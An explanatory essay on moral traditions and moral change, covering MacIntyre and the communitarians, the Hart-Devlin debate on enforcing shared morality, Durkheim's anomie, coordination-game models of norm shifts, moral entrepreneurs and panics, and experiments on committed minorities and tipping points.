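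The difficulty of judging a rival tradition fairly is an indirect argument for taking time, though. People have to learn the rival tradition well enough to see their own from its point of view, which few manage in a year. MacIntyre compared this to learning a second language as thoroughly as a first.

### Taylor, Sandel and Walzer

Three other philosophers made related arguments in the 1980s, mostly against Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it or their idea of a good life.

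The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people who knew very little about themselves could hardly choose anything. To know who they are, he thought, people have to know what matters to them, and that requires a framework in which some things are worth more than others regardless of what they happen to want. People find such frameworks in their society rather than inventing them. Someone who lost their framework completely would be disoriented and unable to take a stand on most important questions. If this is right, a very rapid change in a society's morality could harm people even if the new morality was better, because for a time they would not know how to judge their own lives.

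The American philosopher Michael Sandel objected to the idea of an "unencumbered self", a person whose identity is separate from all her commitments and who can give up any of them. He thought people understand themselves as partly made up of ties they never chose. A man does not decide to love his mother after considering the alternatives, and it would be odd to tell him he should have.

Will Kymlicka and other liberals reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people need not have chosen their attachments but must be able to question them. An oppressed wife, for example, needs to be free to ask whether the usual idea of a good wife is any good. Sandel could still be right that some ties are too deep to revise without serious damage. That would be a reason to take care when asking people to revise them, but it would not show that the ties are good.

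Michael Walzer argued that a social critic seeking reform does best to draw on values the community already holds, because people recognise them and find them hard to ignore. Martin Luther King's appeal to the Constitution in Birmingham is an example. Walzer accepted the uncomfortable consequence that standards of justice vary between communities, and in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) he suggested that the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards.

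People often call all four philosophers communitarians, but none of them is happy with the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism* reports that Taylor and Walzer describe themselves as liberals and that Sandel prefers "republican". MacIntyre wrote in 1991 that he was not and never had been a communitarian, and elsewhere he called some communities "nastily oppressive". He also rejected "conservative", because he thought modern conservatives mostly want to keep an older version of liberal individualism. McPherson thinks MacIntyre was closer to conservatism than he admitted, because building local communities to protect a threatened way of life is very conservative. But McPherson finds MacIntyre's tone unconservative, because a conservative looks first for what is good in the present, whereas *After Virtue* ends by comparing the present to the Dark Ages.

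### Whether the view leads to relativism

MacIntyre argued that even if justice has no standards outside traditions, a tradition's own standards don't settle whether it is right. First, he held that beliefs are true or false of a real world, however people arrive at them. Ancient observers saw the stars as chinks in an outer sphere, and modern ones see distant suns. Both depend on theory for what they see, but one of the theories is wrong. Second, a relativist who declares all traditions equally sound would need to compare them from a position outside them all, and MacIntyre says nobody occupies such a position.

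The second reply is clever, but it shows only that a relativist cannot prove her case, and she might still be right. Much therefore depends on how often traditions do fail by their own standards, and MacIntyre conceded that this is uncommon. Whole nations have held doctrines for centuries that their opponents thought absurd. The test also favors traditions whose claims are hardest to disprove. Villagers who justify the daughters' duty by its results can find out that it doesn't produce them. If they say only that the ancestors commanded it, nothing that happens to the daughters will count against it, so they will never have a crisis.

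MacIntyre's test makes it rational for anyone, anywhere, to prefer the tradition that explains its rival's failure. Critics can object that this means at least one standard of reasoning is not confined to a tradition. MacIntyre accepted that all the traditions he studied recognise the authority of logic, but he thought logic too limited to settle their disputes, and his test requires more than logic. The most defensible reading is probably that people share a few general standards of explanation but get most of their standards of justice from a particular tradition. This is weaker than his claim that there are "rationalities rather than rationality", but it still implies that arguments from general principles alone will rarely be enough for moral reform.

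### Women and dissenters

A tradition in MacIntyre's sense is an argument, and for most of history men decided who could take part. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin centred her criticism on this in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). She pointed out that Aristotle's good life was available to free men because women and slaves did the work that left them time for it. She asked what help a woman deciding how to combine children and a job could expect from writers who thought women unfit for the life they recommended. MacIntyre had argued in 1988 that Aristotelians could drop the exclusion of women and keep the rest. Okin answered that he had not said who would then look after the household.

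Susan Moller Okin objected to Walzer that the "shared understandings" of a caste society, or of one ruled by men, may be those of the dominant group. When all of a society's values support one another and favour the same group, a critic from a subordinate group finds little in them to use. And where women and men disagree about what women owe their families, there is no shared understanding for a critic to interpret.

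Walzer's partial reply is that rulers nearly always claim to govern for everyone's good, so critics can hold them to that claim. Critics can do the same with village fathers who say the custom exists because good parents want all their children settled. This kind of criticism works less well against rulers who say openly that some people count for less.

The same problem affects MacIntyre's account of crises, which requires somebody to notice that the tradition is failing. The daughters may have known for two hundred years that the custom made families miserable. If nobody counted their testimony, the tradition was failing all that time without being considered in crisis. MacIntyre sets conditions for resolving a crisis but doesn't say whose complaints can start one, so his account can protect a bad norm for as long as the people it harms are ignored.

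In a 1985 article on the communitarian critics of liberalism, Amy Gutmann worried for dissenters, remarking that the critics seem to want us to live in Salem without believing in witches. The people of Salem in 1692 had the strong shared morality that these critics miss, and they used it to justify hanging their neighbours as witches. Gutmann thought that a community's values can improve a society that protects individual rights but cannot replace those rights.

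MacIntyre's later work partly answers both critics. In the preface to the 1998 edition of his *Short History of Ethics*, he repeated that Aristotle had been wrong to exclude women. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he argued that everyone depends on other people's care in childhood, illness and old age, that moral philosophers including Aristotle had mostly ignored this, and that feminist philosophers had begun to correct it. His last book presents the Soviet novelist Vasily Grossman as one of its models of good reasoning. Lutz recounts that Grossman began as a compliant writer and became a witness against Soviet tyranny.

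These are real concessions, and the book on dependence is a fair example of a tradition being repaired in the way MacIntyre described. But the repair took Aristotelians over two thousand years, and it came after women had won places in universities through mostly liberal arguments. Grossman is also a hard case. MacIntyre explains him by his commitment to truthfulness, and notes that many others with the same education and background never changed. Gutmann's point was that a society that relies on such people to correct its morality needs to protect them.

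### People who belong to several traditions

MacIntyre's theory is simplest for people who have only one tradition, but he knew that many people do not. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who lives among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. This person calls one town Doire Colmcille, after the saint who founded it, when speaking to the Irish, but the English settlers call it Londonderry. Using either name means taking a side on whose town it is, and neither language has a neutral name for it.

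MacIntyre thinks that people who know two ways of thinking from the inside are in a painful but valuable position, because only they can compare the two from within. Aquinas was one of them. Most people in a modern city are less like him. A nurse, for example, may have learned about duty from a Catholic grandmother, about fairness from her trade union and about freedom from novels, and never have felt that she had to choose between them. MacIntyre would say that she has only fragments of different traditions. When asked what someone with no settled tradition should do, he answered that it depends on who they are and how they understand themselves.

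That is honest, but it gives her little guidance, and anyone who wants to reason with her on her own terms, including the designers of an AI system meant to do so, has no simple way to say what those terms are. She may also be better off than he allows. Her grandmother's morality requires her to give up her job for her father, while on her union's view unpaid work is exploitation. Each gives her an objection to the other that she would not have found alone.

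### Confucians and Aristotelians

MacIntyre tested his view outside the West in a 1991 essay on Confucian and Aristotelian ethics. Both traditions describe morality as the formation of character rather than a set of restrictions on people competing for their own advantage, but MacIntyre called them incommensurable. Sim (2009) explains in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* that he meant each has its own standards of interpretation, explanation and justification, so they can agree about particular virtues and still have no common measure for deciding between them. Ritual propriety is central for Confucians, and Aristotle has no real equivalent. Aristotle's virtues belong to citizens of a Greek city, a kind of community that early China did not have.

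The Aristotelian and Confucian traditions understand the duty to parents differently. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that children should feed their parents before themselves because they owe their parents their existence. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people now think feeding their parents is enough to fulfil this duty. He says that they feed their dogs and horses too, and that without reverence there is no difference. So a son who pays for an excellent carer and phones on Sundays might satisfy an Aristotelian who thinks of the duty as a debt, but a Confucian would also want to know whether he speaks to his parents with reverence.

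Slingerland, in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, agrees with MacIntyre that matching Confucian virtues with Aristotle's tells us little, because each virtue depends on the theories around it. Sim disputes the stronger claim that the two systems are incommensurable. MacIntyre's position is milder than what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* calls radical incommensurability, the view that members of different traditions cannot even be talking about the same thing. He thought Confucians and Aristotelians could learn each other's standards, write the history of each other's difficulties, and discover that one of them had the better explanation.

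Taylor has suggested a less demanding form of agreement, in which people from different traditions accept the same norms, such as basic human rights, but still disagree about the reasons for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such agreement would probably be limited. Everyone may reject cruel punishment, for instance, but some Muslims hold that amputating a thief's hand is not cruel, while most liberals are sure that it is.

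Something like Taylor's agreement exists within East Asia, at least on care for parents. According to the encyclopedia, people there take the duty for granted but dispute how to fulfil it. Mainland China, Japan and Singapore legally require children to support elderly parents, while Korea and Hong Kong have relied more on tax relief and housing benefits that make care at home easier. The sense of duty also seems to persist after emigration. According to a 2001 newspaper report, 42 per cent of Asian Americans helped to care for or support older relatives, compared with fewer than one in five white Americans. Nearly three-quarters of the Asian Americans said they ought to be doing more.

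## Shared morality as a condition of social order

The argument from social order is that people need shared norms to cooperate, whatever the content of those norms. For example, people who disagree about why children should look after their parents may still need to agree on who will do it. If the argument is right, rapid change is dangerous even when the new norms are better, because for a time people cannot rely on one another. Communitarians make a different claim, that people need a shared framework to know who they are.

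### Durkheim on anomie

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1858–1917) introduced the idea of anomie in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) and developed it in *Suicide* (1897). Anomie is a condition in which a society's norms no longer define what people may want or what they can expect from others. Durkheim described it as "derangement" and "an insatiable will", though writers often translate it as "normlessness".

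Durkheim thought that human wants have no natural limit, and that people are content when their society gives them a rough idea of what someone in their position can hope for. A sudden change upsets that idea, and a new one takes time to form. He therefore expected suicides to rise during economic booms as well as slumps, and he collected figures that he thought showed this. Hardship could not explain a rise during a boom. If he was right, a village that abruptly dropped the youngest daughter's duty might distress even the people it freed. A father would not know how much help he could ask for, and his children would not know when they had done enough.

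National suicide rates are weak evidence for this mechanism, because an economic boom also moves people to cities and away from their families. Durkheim also gives less support to a uniform morality than his conservative readers might hope. He thought simple societies hold together because their members are alike, and modern ones largely because people who do different work depend on one another. A surgeon and a baker can rely on each other while disagreeing about sex and religion, as long as both follow settled rules about work and payment.

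### Devlin's comparison with treason

In September 1957 a British government committee under Sir John Wolfenden recommended decriminalising homosexual behaviour between consenting adults in private. *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* (1990) quotes the committee's principle that it is "not the duty of the law to concern itself with immorality as such". Devlin attacked this principle in a lecture to the British Academy, published in 1959, and the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him. Burra's course packet for philosophy students, *HUL 360* (2018), reprints the lecture and part of Hart's book *Law, Liberty and Morality*.

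Devlin began with the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to murder. If the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, he argued, a person could give up its protection. Since no one can, he concluded that the law must also protect moral principles on which society depends. Devlin described a society as a community of ideas about how to live. Monogamy came to England with Christianity, but in his view it remains because it is "built into the house in which we live". Devlin thought a non-Christian who wants to live in that society has to accept monogamy, even if he could prove that polygamy is better.

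Devlin then compared immorality with treason. A society may defend its government against subversion, and he thought it needed an established morality just as much as a government. He concluded that there can be no theoretical limit to laws against immorality, even when the immorality is private. In his example, a man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but society would suffer if half the population did the same, and nobody can say in advance how many people must get drunk before the law may intervene.

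In practice he was more cautious. He wanted the law to allow as much freedom as the integrity of society permits, respect privacy where possible, and enforce only minimum standards. He also advised lawmakers to be slow to act on new moral questions, because the indignation behind a law may fade within a generation and leave the law without support. This advice applies to enforcing a moral norm as well as to relaxing one.

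### Hart's reply

Hart explained the rule about consent as paternalism, since a law can protect people from themselves without enforcing morality for its own sake. He also doubted that every society is entitled to preserve itself. If a society were mainly devoted to persecuting a minority, its disintegration might be morally better than its survival.

Hart mainly objected that Devlin had produced no evidence. Devlin had said history shows that a loosening of moral bonds is often the first stage of social disintegration, but he gave no examples. Hart thought the claim deserved no more respect than the Emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He suspected Devlin of assuming that morality is a seamless web, so that anyone who breaks a sexual norm will probably break the norms against theft and violence too.

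Hart also thought Devlin's claim looked obvious because of a confusion. No society could survive without some norms against killing, stealing and dishonesty. But Devlin seemed to infer from this that a society is identical with its present morality, so any change in that morality destroys the society. By that standard, England would have become a different society whenever its people changed their minds about divorce. Hart compared moral change to a peaceful change of constitution, which a society can survive and even benefit from.

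Devlin answered in a footnote that he claimed only that immorality, like subversion, is capable of threatening a society. He added that a game cannot exist without rules, but that changing a rule does not always produce a different game. This retreat is sensible, but it gives up most of the argument. Almost any widespread change in behaviour could harm a society, so lawmakers need evidence of how likely the harm is, which Hart had asked for.

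Hart later separated two claims, which *Enforcing a Shared Morality* presents together. The disintegration thesis is that a shared morality prevents a society from falling apart or weakening. The conservative thesis is that the majority has a right to treat its moral environment as valuable and defend it from change. Historical evidence could count against the disintegration thesis, which is a prediction, but could not refute the conservative thesis. Defenders of the conservative thesis still have to explain why the majority's wishes should outweigh the liberty of the people it would punish. For example, a man's love of his village's custom of cooking for funerals hardly justifies imprisoning a neighbour who doesn't cook. The conservative thesis also does little to secure moral stability, because a majority that comes to prefer a new norm could claim the same right to adopt it.

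Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expected most readers to find the disintegration thesis and the analogy with treason indefensible. According to Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s had generally declared Hart the clear winner, but well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the better case. These contributors could have sided with Devlin without expecting societies to collapse, because he had other arguments. Feinberg took one of them seriously, which was that judges punish a malicious offender more than a merciful one for the same crime, and this is puzzling if the law is concerned only with harm. Feinberg answered that a system designed to prevent harm must still treat offenders fairly, just as football needs fair rules although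 its purpose is not moral.

*The Hart/Devlin Debate* also distinguishes Devlin's "social" legal moralism from a "critical" kind. Hart used "critical morality" to mean the principles people use to judge a society's accepted morality. Someone who wants the law to enforce those principles can side with Devlin against Hart and still see no reason to protect a norm merely because most people share it.

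### Whether disgust is a moral position

Devlin proposed to identify a society's morality by the judgment of the "right-minded man", whom he pictured as a juror. For the law's purposes, a practice is immoral if any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree, after discussion, that it is. He accepted that their judgment might be largely a matter of feeling. He took deep disgust as a good sign that a practice was reaching the limits of tolerance, but he also required a deliberate judgment that it injured society.

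The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in a 1966 article, *Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals*, that disgust is not a moral position. Someone who takes a moral position must be able to give reasons for it and apply them consistently. Prejudices, bare emotional reactions, plainly false beliefs about the facts and opinions repeated from somebody else do not count as reasons. A man who says that homosexuality makes him sick has only described his own reaction. If most of his neighbours have only the same reaction, their agreement is not a moral consensus for the law to defend.

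Dworkin's demand for reasons is a stronger objection to coercion than to deferring to custom in one's own life. A man who faces prison for breaking a custom is entitled to ask what harm he has done. The demand seems to conflict with the knowledge argument, since the Tukanoan cook is right to follow a method she cannot explain, but she isn't punishing anybody.

### What mixed expectations cost

People can also depend on a norm whose original reasons were bad or arbitrary. Drivers, for example, have good reason to use whichever side of the road everyone else uses. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) treats the choice of side as a pure coordination game, in which people gain only by making the same choice.

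Suppose neighbours in a village often repair each other's roofs. Under the old norm, whoever receives help owes a favour later, while under a new one, the recipient pays on the day. Two neighbours who both follow the old norm each gain 6 units a year, and two who both follow the new one each gain 8. If one expects a favour and the other expects money, they quarrel, and each gains only 1. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) uses a harsher version in which people who follow different norms gain nothing.

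Let *p* be the share of villagers who follow the old norm. If neighbours pair up at random, their expected gains are

old norm: 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*

new norm: 1*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 7*p*.

| Share following the new norm | Gain from the old norm | Gain from the new norm | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 25% | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
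| 75% | 2.25 | 6.25 | 5.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

A villager who switches alone falls from 6 units to 1, although everyone would be better off under the new norm. A villager gains by switching only when more than five-twelfths of the village (about 42 per cent) have already switched. When the village is evenly divided, both groups do worse than everyone did before the change, and the average does not return to 6 until five-sixths of the villagers follow the new norm. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) adds a penalty for leaving the default option in a game of this type. In the village example, a penalty of 1 unit would raise the threshold from 42 per cent to 50.

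So conservatives are right that a change can damage cooperation even when it leads to a better norm. In this game, however, slower change does more damage. If the share of villagers following the new norm rises steadily from none to all, villagers average 5 units a year during the transition, however long it lasts. Over a two-year transition, each villager loses 2 units compared with keeping the old norm, and the new norm makes up that loss in one year. Over a twenty-year transition, the loss is 20 units and takes ten years to make up. In September 1967 Sweden avoided a mixed period by moving its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night.

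People seldom change their moral norms on an agreed date. They change their minds at different times, often privately, and others find out only by offending them. A rapid change of opinion can leave a village as divided as a slow one if half the people haven't heard about it or refuse to go along. Frequent changes are worse, because one may begin before the villagers have all adopted the last. On this argument, people should change their norms seldom, and do so together and openly.

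### England and Wales after 1967

Devlin's prediction faced a rough test after Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men aged 21 or over in England and Wales in July 1967. Scotland followed in 1980 and Northern Ireland in 1982. If private immorality threatened society as treason does, England should have been in visibly greater trouble than its neighbours by the end of the 1970s, but it was not. Northern Ireland, which kept the old law longest, had by far the most political violence, for reasons unrelated to the law.

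Recorded crime and divorce rose in England after 1967, and a defender of Devlin might cite this as support for his view. But crime had been rising since the 1950s, and Parliament also made divorce easier in these years. If the seamless web existed, violence and theft should have become more common as people abandoned the old sexual norm. Crime surveys instead show a large fall from the mid-1990s, when acceptance of homosexuality was growing quickly.

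This history is strong evidence against the claim that the change would lead to disintegration within a couple of generations. It is weaker evidence against a gradual weakening of trust or family ties, since so much else changed in Britain over the same period. It also does not test very rapid moral change, because Parliament waited ten years after the Wolfenden report and public acceptance took decades longer. Devlin did not say when disintegration should appear or how to measure it, so his defenders can always say that it has not happened yet. Turkel argues in *Testing Durkheim* that empirical tests also cannot confirm or refute the central hypotheses of Durkheim's theories of law, and that evidence is better used to make them more specific.

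### Tight and loose cultures

*Differences between tight and loose cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011) compares 33 nations. It defines a culture as tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if its norms are weak and its tolerance high. In the study, 6,823 people judged how appropriate 12 kinds of behaviour, such as kissing, arguing and eating, were in 15 settings, including banks, funerals and buses (Catt, 2011, *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries*).

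Pakistan ranked among the tightest nations and the Netherlands among the loosest. The Netherlands is an orderly country, so a society can evidently tolerate considerable deviance without becoming disorderly. However, the survey measured how strictly people enforce norms in everyday situations, so Dutch people may tolerate an argument on a bus and still agree almost completely about fraud and murder.

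Tight cultures also tend to have faced more threats, such as scarce resources and high population density. This fits the idea that people enforce norms more strictly when they have more to lose from failing to coordinate. *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017) explored this idea with a mathematical model and computer simulations. In populations with a high need for coordination, agents tried fewer new strategies and were slow to change even when conditions made a new norm desirable. If real societies behave like the model, those that depend most on shared norms will also find it hardest to replace a bad one.

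A survey taken at one time cannot show whether strict norms helped the threatened societies survive or whether danger merely made people less tolerant. It also cannot show how fast any country's norms were changing. All 33 nations were intact enough to survey, so the comparison leaves out any society that had already disintegrated, whether from too little shared morality or too much.

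## Moral entrepreneurs, moral crusades and moral panics

A moral entrepreneur is a person or group that campaigns to create, change or enforce a moral rule. A moral crusade is an organised campaign of this kind. When a village moves from exchanging favours to paying for help, for example, the first people to switch lose by it, so somebody usually has to persuade them. Traditionalists distrust moral entrepreneurs because they can replace a norm before anyone has found out what it did. Sociologists have distrusted them too, but usually because many of the crusades they studied defended an old norm against a new group or habit.

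### Rule creators and rule enforcers

The American sociologist Howard Becker introduced the idea of the moral entrepreneur in *Outsiders* (1963). He argued that an act counts as deviant only because some group has made a rule against it and applies the rule to particular people, so sociologists should ask who wanted the rule and how they got it.

Becker divided moral entrepreneurs into rule creators and rule enforcers. His typical rule creator is a crusading reformer who sees some evil as total and is not satisfied until there is a rule against it. Such people are often self-righteous, but many also want to help those they restrain. A successful crusade often leaves behind an organisation to enforce the new rule. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015), a study of police officers who monitor cannabis shops in Rotterdam, notes that Becker's enforcer is less naive and more pragmatic than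 his rule creator. An officer without a crusader's zeal may overlook small breaches, which can prevent a backlash while opinion is divided. But enforcers also have jobs to protect, and Becker observed that their agencies tend to claim both that they are succeeding and that the problem is as bad as ever.

Becker's main example is the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, a federal law intended to suppress use of the drug. In Becker's account, few Americans had worried about marijuana before the 1920s, and the authorities barely enforced the local laws against it. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics then decided that marijuana fell within its jurisdiction, supplied the press with alarming stories, and overcame the public's indifference, and the resulting Act made marijuana users a new class of outsiders.

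*Howard S. Becker, Outsiders*, an unsigned commentary on the book, finds the evidence for this account thin. Becker relied partly on hearsay, and the Bureau's records were not yet open to researchers. In an index that listed over 50,000 articles a year, he found only four magazine articles about marijuana in the two years to June 1937 and 17 in the next two, so any press campaign the Bureau ran was weak. In the early 1930s the Bureau had also tried to avoid responsibility for marijuana by promoting a uniform state law, and Becker did not explain why it changed its mind.

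The historian Adam Rathge traces American medical debate and legal restrictions on cannabis back nearly a century before the Marihuana Tax Act. Musto (1972), in *The History of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937*, attributes the law largely to political pressure on the federal government, some of it from enforcement agencies. So the Bureau probably responded to alarm as well as spreading it. The commentary still supports Becker's suspicion of enforcers, because Harry Anslinger, the Bureau's head, gave high figures for drug use when he wanted more money or powers and low ones when he feared criticism.

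### Temperance as a contest over status

Joseph Gusfield, another American sociologist, asked why people join moral crusades. *Class Politics and Status Politics* (Gusfield, 1963), an extract from his book *Symbolic Crusade*, distinguishes conflicts over material interests from conflicts over prestige. He saw the American campaign against alcohol as mainly a conflict over prestige. Native-born, middle-class Protestants, many of them from small towns and the countryside, were losing prestige to Catholic immigrants in the cities. Even where nobody obeyed it, a law against drinking would show that the country honoured the Protestants' way of life.

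Gusfield also described how the campaigners at first saw the drinker as a repentant sinner whom they could help. Later they saw him as an enemy who rejected their norm altogether, and they turned from persuasion to law. Once opponents openly deny that a norm is right, its defenders may care more about winning a public victory than about changing anyone's behaviour.

A purely symbolic reading of temperance leaves out the practical harms of both drink and Prohibition. Prohibition threatened people's livelihoods in Hermann, Missouri, a German-American town that made wine. Drunkenness harmed drinkers and the wives and children who depended on them. Ruonavaara (2021), in *Moral regulation as status politics*, treats Gusfield's theory as a possible explanation of why people take part in movements like temperance. The theory cannot show whether a movement's cause is good, because a person who joins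 for the sake of her group's standing may still be right about drink.

### How a moral panic develops

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm that is out of proportion to the supposed moral threat. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) by studying reactions to the Mods and Rockers, two groups of young people with different clothes and music.

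Over the cold Easter weekend of 1964, bored young people in the seaside town of Clacton scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts. The damage came to about £500. National newspapers reported the disturbance as a day of terror and predicted more trouble at the next public holiday. They also turned ordinary things, such as scooters and a certain kind of jacket, into symbols of violence.

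Editors, bishops and politicians then condemned the young people, while experts explained what had gone wrong with them. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history", and people spread rumours that the government had sent troops. Large numbers of police prepared for the next holiday, magistrates imposed heavy penalties, and Parliament passed a law against malicious damage.

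These measures may have made matters worse. Young people learned from the publicity where to find excitement and that Mods and Rockers were supposed to be enemies, so some came to the resorts to play the parts. Sociologists call this deviance amplification. According to Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, the reaction during a panic may instead halt the behaviour or change it into something else.

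By the time Stanley Cohen published his book, the Mods and Rockers had almost disappeared from public attention. He suggested several reasons why panics end, though he later called them guesswork. People get bored, campaigners lose credibility after too many false alarms, or the new behaviour becomes part of ordinary life.

*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) contrasts this British model with an American one by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, whose 1994 book lists five criteria for a moral panic. There must be concern about some conduct, hostility towards the people responsible for it, and a fair amount of consensus that the threat is serious. The alarm must be disproportionate, and it must be volatile, meaning that it appears suddenly and may vanish as quickly.

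Garland thinks the list omits moral soul-searching and the belief that the conduct is a symptom of something larger, both of which mattered to Stanley Cohen. He illustrates both with the public reaction to the killing of several teenagers in London in early 2007. Police figures showed murders and gun crime falling, but a Conservative spokesman, Alan Duncan, said that Britain needed to be "recivilized". He cited as evidence, among other things, that the British had the most asthma sufferers in the European Union and were its worst linguists.

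This way of thinking resembles Devlin's argument about social disintegration. If morality is a seamless web, any breach is a sign that the whole is disintegrating, and a fight on a beach is as alarming as a collapse of the family. A conservative who accepts Devlin's premise will find it hard to recognise a moral panic, because no reaction will seem disproportionate.

### Out of proportion to what

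Critics of the concept of moral panic ask how anyone can know that a reaction is excessive, since there is no common scale for harm and public anger. Suppose a new drug kills three people in a town in one year and alcohol kills 300, but the local paper gives the drug ten times as much space. Each death from the drug then gets a thousand times as much coverage as a death from alcohol, which looks absurd. But if drinkers outnumber the drug's users a hundred to one, the two are equally dangerous to those who take them. And if deaths from the drug double every year, they will exceed deaths from alcohol within seven years. Whether the paper is overreacting depends on which comparison is relevant and on how many people the drug is expected to kill in the future.

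Cohen accepts part of this criticism. He agrees that statistics cannot settle what an event symbolises or how much it ought to matter. But he points out that people in a panic also make factual claims, which anyone can check. If records show about 200 false claims for asylum a year, it is an exaggeration to say that bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country. Erich Goode defends the concept in a similar way in his study of the 1960s alarm about LSD, where he finds sensational anecdotes and bogus claims.

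The term "moral panic" is most useful for criticising a campaign's factual claims, and much less useful when people agree on the facts but disagree about how bad they are. For example, a man who is horrified that his neighbours no longer keep the sabbath may be right that church attendance has fallen.

Sociologists have also applied the term "moral panic" selectively. Stanley Cohen concedes that its users came from a left-liberal consensus and mostly chose conservative targets. He even says he would like to encourage something like moral panics about mass atrocities, because he thinks the public reacts too little to atrocities. A conservative can fairly reply that "moral panic" is then often just a name for alarm the speaker doesn't share.

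### How a minority changes a norm

Many campaigns fail. Sunstein, who coined the term "norm entrepreneur" in his 1996 article *Social Norms and Social Roles*, thought that campaigners succeed where a norm is weaker than it looks. Many people may follow it only because they expect disapproval if they stop. A campaigner who openly breaks the norm with allies makes it easier for others to stop following it. If enough people join, they create what Sunstein called a norm cascade, a rapid shift in what people approve and condemn.

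The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar sequence among governments in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Committed campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. After a tipping point, often about a third of governments, others follow quickly to protect their reputations. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. For example, about sixty governments supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and over 120 signed a treaty that December. In this account, most adopters join after the serious argument is over, so their large number is weak evidence that the norm is right.

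The economist Timur Kuran explained why such shifts surprise people. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's real views because of social pressure. In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, he imagined ten people, each with a threshold, the share of the population that must openly object before that person will. The same figures can describe ten households that privately dislike the youngest daughter's duty. The first household objects whatever the others do. The second and third will object once 20 per cent have, the fourth once 30 per cent have, and so on up to the ninth at 80 per cent. The tenth won't object before everyone else has.

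One household is only 10 per cent of the village, so nobody joins it, and the custom looks secure. Then something, perhaps a daughter's illness, lowers the second household's threshold from 20 to 10 per cent. It objects, which brings in the third household, then the fourth, until nine of the ten oppose the custom. A visitor who asked people their opinions before and after would think the village had become irrational, although only one household's threshold had changed.

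Rapid change in public opinion is therefore not always a sign of hasty thinking. The villagers may have reached their conclusions privately over thirty years. But the same pressure can sustain the new norm. If families who miss the old custom now keep quiet about it, support for the reform may be weaker than it looks, as support for the custom was. Conservatives who complain that people are afraid to defend old norms may be right, but then they should also doubt how willingly earlier generations obeyed those norms.

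### An experiment on committed minorities

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a determined minority must be to change a social convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. People could see only their own partner's choice, but each group soon settled on one name.

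The researchers then added confederates, who always used a different name and made up between 15 and 35 per cent of a group. The rest of the group hardly changed when the confederates were less than about 25 per cent, but at about 25 per cent their name generally took over. In one case, a single extra person made the difference.

A simplified calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary player uses whichever name most of their last 12 partners used, and tosses a coin if it is a tie. Let *c* be the share of the group who are committed to the new name and *x* the share using it now. In a large group, the share using it later will be

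*c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary player chooses the new name after meeting 12 random partners. Repeating the calculation until *x* stops changing gives these results:

| Committed minority | Share finally using the new name |
|---|---|
| 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 24% | 30% |
| 25% | 100% |

A few players happen to meet the committed minority several times in a row and switch. If the minority is small, these converts soon meet enough people using the old name to switch back. Above the threshold, each convert helps to convert more than one other player, and the old name disappears. In the earlier example of favours and payment, a villager who knew how many others had switched would wait until 42 per cent had done so. Here a smaller group can start the change because people judge from their own limited experience.

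The 25 per cent threshold depends on how many past partners players judge from. If they judge from their last 100 partners instead of 12, the calculated threshold rises to about 39 per cent. People who have followed a moral norm all their lives are probably more like the players who judge from 100, which suggests that moral norms are harder to overturn than names in a game.

The experiment also left out most of what makes a norm moral. Nobody thought it was wrong to call a face by another name, and nobody could punish those who did. The confederates never gave in, and no equally stubborn group defended the old name. A village in which a quarter of people will never abandon the custom and a quarter will never accept it may stay divided. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can abandon a convention even if most of them see nothing wrong with it. Researchers have since found similar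 effects among AI agents.

### Who gains from a campaign and who pays

Traditionalists suspect that campaigners win admiration for changing a norm while other people live with the results. *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), by the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, describes part of this problem, which is that some people take part in public moral discussion in order to make others think well of their morality. These grandstanders tend to compete. If one villager calls the daughters' duty unkind, the next calls it cruel, and a third compares it to slavery. Each may end up defending a position that nobody would have reached by thinking about the daughters.

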